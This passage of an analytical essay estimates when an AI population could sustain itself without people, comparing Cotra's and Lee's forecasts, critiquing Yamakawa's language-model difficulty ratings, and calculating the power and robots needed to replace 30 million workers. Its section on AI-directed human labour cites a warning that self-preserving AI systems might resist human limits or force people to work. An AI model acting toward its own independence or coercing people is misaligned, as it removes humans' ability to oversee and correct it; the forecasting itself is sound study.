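AI systems might take over the thinking long before robots can do the physical work. Cotra expects halfway cases like this to matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. She describes an AI population that survives with the help of people doing unskilled labour, who wear cameras on their heads and get instructions through earpieces, so they don't need to understand the machines.

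Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He estimates it would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

Others see AI-directed human labour as a route to full automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could design robots and manage the people who build them. Forethought argues that AI-directed labour could in principle spread quickly, although regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace. It also argues that once people were working as efficiently as they could, further demand would encourage companies to build robots, though people might choose not to automate all physical work.

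Instructions from an AI system through an earpiece can't replace every skill. A novice told which pipe to weld still can't weld it. According to the IEA, more than half of energy workers are in applied technical roles such as electrician, pipefitter and power-line worker, compared with a quarter of workers in the whole economy. The IEA finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for these workers, because their work is mostly manual. Companies might therefore find it easier to replace a power plant's planners than its welders.

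The halfway case needs less new electricity than full automation but more energy overall. Directing 30 million people would take about 2.7 GW of computing if the AI did as much thinking as the workers' own brains. There would be no robots to power, but the people would need food, homes and transport. At the world average of 2,300 watts each, they would use 69 GW of primary energy, or about twice that counting childhood and retirement. Robots doing the same jobs would take about 15 GW of gas. Most of the people's energy use is already happening, so it wouldn't require new power plants.

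Human workers would also have some bargaining power as long as AI needed them. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, suggests that people could trade physical work for the benefits of AI, and could prolong the arrangement by holding back technology that would make AI independent. He warns that self-preserving AI systems might resist this or try to force people to work. He also thinks people might accept the arrangement willingly if it improved their lives.

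### Yamakawa's 21 technologies

Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, has tried to estimate how hard it would be for AI and robots to last without human help. He asked ChatGPT what they would need, and combined its answers with his own knowledge into a list of 21 technologies. They include self-repair, spare parts, a sustainable energy supply, sensing, several kinds of machine learning, and ethical judgement.

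He then had language models rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Level 1 means a few months to several years, level 3 a few decades, and level 5 possibly more than a century. The models gave each technology four ratings, one each for AI systems with people on hand to help, with people helping from a distance, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

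Three of the five runs used versions of ChatGPT and two used Google's Gemini. In four of them, the difficulty rose as human help decreased and was greatest in space. For AI alone on Earth, two of these four runs gave estimates of a century or more for many of the technologies. The other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concludes that fully independent AI would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology.

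The fifth run, with Gemini, reversed the order for every technology, rating the task hardest with people on hand and easiest alone in space. Yamakawa takes this seriously and discusses why space might help, such as its abundant sunlight and lack of regulators. It seems more likely that the model had the scale backwards. Another run with Gemini had given the usual order, so the model didn't reverse it consistently.

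The four runs that agree are also weak evidence, because language models learn from much of the same text and so aren't independent. One of the ChatGPT versions had no training data from after September 2021. The century in the conclusion comes partly from the scale, whose top level is "over a century". Yamakawa matched the scale to lengths of time only after an earlier experiment. Some of the hardest items, such as following human ethics with no humans present, have little to do with keeping AI running. Yamakawa says that predictions like these aren't very credible, though he thinks many human forecasts are no better. His list is more useful as a checklist than the ratings are as a forecast, but it contains no estimates of workers, machines or energy.

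### The two forecasts and what would change them

Cotra and Lee do explain their reasoning. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and she adds in Planned Obsolescence that one might exist within five. Lee's median is 50 years, and Lee gives such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never existing.

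Cotra's forecast for factories depends largely on her forecast for software. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI systems to be able to do AI research without people, even if badly, within the next couple of years. Perhaps three years after that, people would only slow the research down. The resulting systems would learn new physical skills from far less data, and taking over the chain of mines, fabs and power plants would then mainly require making and deploying enough robots. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI systems were clever enough within ten years, but he expects the robots' bodies to take much longer, according to Cotra's account of what he wrote on Twitter.

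Both have said what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories make. She would move her date later if general-purpose robotics made no progress, or if robots weren't taking over more of the AI supply chain.

Lee will watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Humanoids are his main warning sign because he expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs, with people doing the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. A boom in cheap, reliable humanoids would make him think he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because factories could fit bigger knobs to the machines they operate.

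Humanoid output is doubling every six months, so production already looks a little like that boom. But few of the robots do useful work yet, and nobody publishes a comparable data series for repair costs or the quality of hands. The evidence so far fits Lee's test on numbers, but it isn't yet enough to judge reliability, which he considers just as important.

### The power needed to replace 30 million workers

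The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It takes 30 million as a round figure for Cotra's tens of millions and treats every job as physical. It uses the central figures in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, where a robot draws 1 kilowatt and replaces about four people, and computing adds 91 watts per worker:

robots: 30 million ÷ 4 × 1 kW = 7.5 GW

computing: 30 million × 91 W = 2.7 GW

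The whole machine workforce would draw 10.2 GW. Data centres draw about 55 GW on average, and their draw grew by about 8 GW in 2025, so the machine workforce would use about as much as 15 months of growth at that pace. The 10.2 GW would come on top of the 55 GW because it covers only the machines that do the work, not the computers running the AI systems they support.

The power needed to replace human workers is also small compared with the energy their industries handle. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the electricity sector had 22.6 million workers in 2024, an average of about 144 kilowatts per worker. A machine that replaced one of them would use 340 watts, or 0.2% of that.

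Heavy industry gives similar results. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 MWh, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. At that rate, a smelter that made 500,000 tonnes a year would draw about 860 megawatts. If it had 2,000 workers, their replacements would add 0.7 megawatts.

Workers and energy need to be counted over the same part of the economy. Machines replacing the narrow count of 2.6 million workers would draw about 0.9 GW, compared with 55 GW for the data centres alone. Machines replacing everyone in the electricity sector would draw 7.7 GW, but the grid they ran would carry nearly 3,300 GW. In both cases, the machines would draw less than 2% of the power used by the data centres or carried by the grid.

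Making the chips and servers adds to the industry's own energy use, but how much is uncertain. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, says data on the energy use of AI hardware are limited. It cites an estimate by the French company Mistral that making the hardware caused 11% of the emissions from its Large 2 model. Emissions are only a rough guide to energy, but the estimate suggests running AI hardware takes much more energy than making it.

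Robots would be harder to obtain than the power to run them. The 7.5 million robots in the illustration are about 470 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The present supply of precision gears is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, filling the jobs would take 15 years if none of the robots wore out. If each robot lasted three years, factories would have to make 2.5 million a year to replace those that wore out. Denain and Rivière thought production in that range was clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surged, but the replacements would take up most or all of it.

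Chips would be less of a problem at the central figure. The work would need about 230,000 servers containing 1.8 million H100-class chips, an eighth of the computing capacity of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026. With 100 times as much computing per worker, it would need about 12 times the world's capacity at that date.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the central case. Only the rows on robot lifetime include the energy used to make robots, at 30 GJ per robot. They count all of that energy as electricity, which somewhat overstates it.

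| What changes | Robots in use | Power for robots | Power for computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central case) | 7.5 million | 7.5 GW | 2.7 GW | 10 GW |
| 3 million workers | 750,000 | 0.75 GW | 0.27 GW | 1 GW |
| 100 million workers | 25 million | 25 GW | 9 GW | 34 GW |
| Half the jobs are desk jobs | 3.8 million | 3.8 GW | 2.7 GW | 6.5 GW |
| 10 times the computing per worker | 7.5 million | 7.5 GW | 27 GW | 35 GW |
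| 100 times the computing per worker | 7.5 million | 7.5 GW | 270 GW | 280 GW |
| One person per robot, because robots are often idle | 30 million | 7.5 GW | 2.7 GW | 10 GW |
| One person per robot, because robots are slow | 30 million | 30 GW | 11 GW | 41 GW |
| Maintenance load of 0.5 | 15 million | 15 GW | 5.5 GW | 20 GW |
| Maintenance load of 0.9 | 75 million | 75 GW | 27 GW | 102 GW |
| Robots last three years | 7.5 million | 9.9 GW | 2.7 GW | 13 GW |
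| Robots last three months | 7.5 million | 36 GW | 2.7 GW | 39 GW |

Computing has by far the largest effect on the power needed. At 100 times the central figure, which is still within Carlsmith's main range, the machine workforce would draw five times as much power as all of today's data centres. No assumption about the robots' bodies has a comparable effect unless the maintenance load approaches 1.

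If each robot replaces one person instead of four because it works slowly, the total power needed rises. If the reason is that robots sit idle for part of the time, more of them have to be built, but the total power needed stays the same.

Robot lifetime matters more for factories than for power. If robots lasted three months, the power needed would nearly quadruple, but factories would have to make 30 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière think factories could reach at most half that rate by the end of 2030, unless things go unusually well.

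Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once, and most of the errors would multiply together. If robots worked at a quarter of a person's pace, had a maintenance load of 0.5 and needed 100 times as much computing, replacing 30 million workers would take about 2,200 GW, or two thirds of the world's electricity. Computing would account for 97% of that 2,200 GW.
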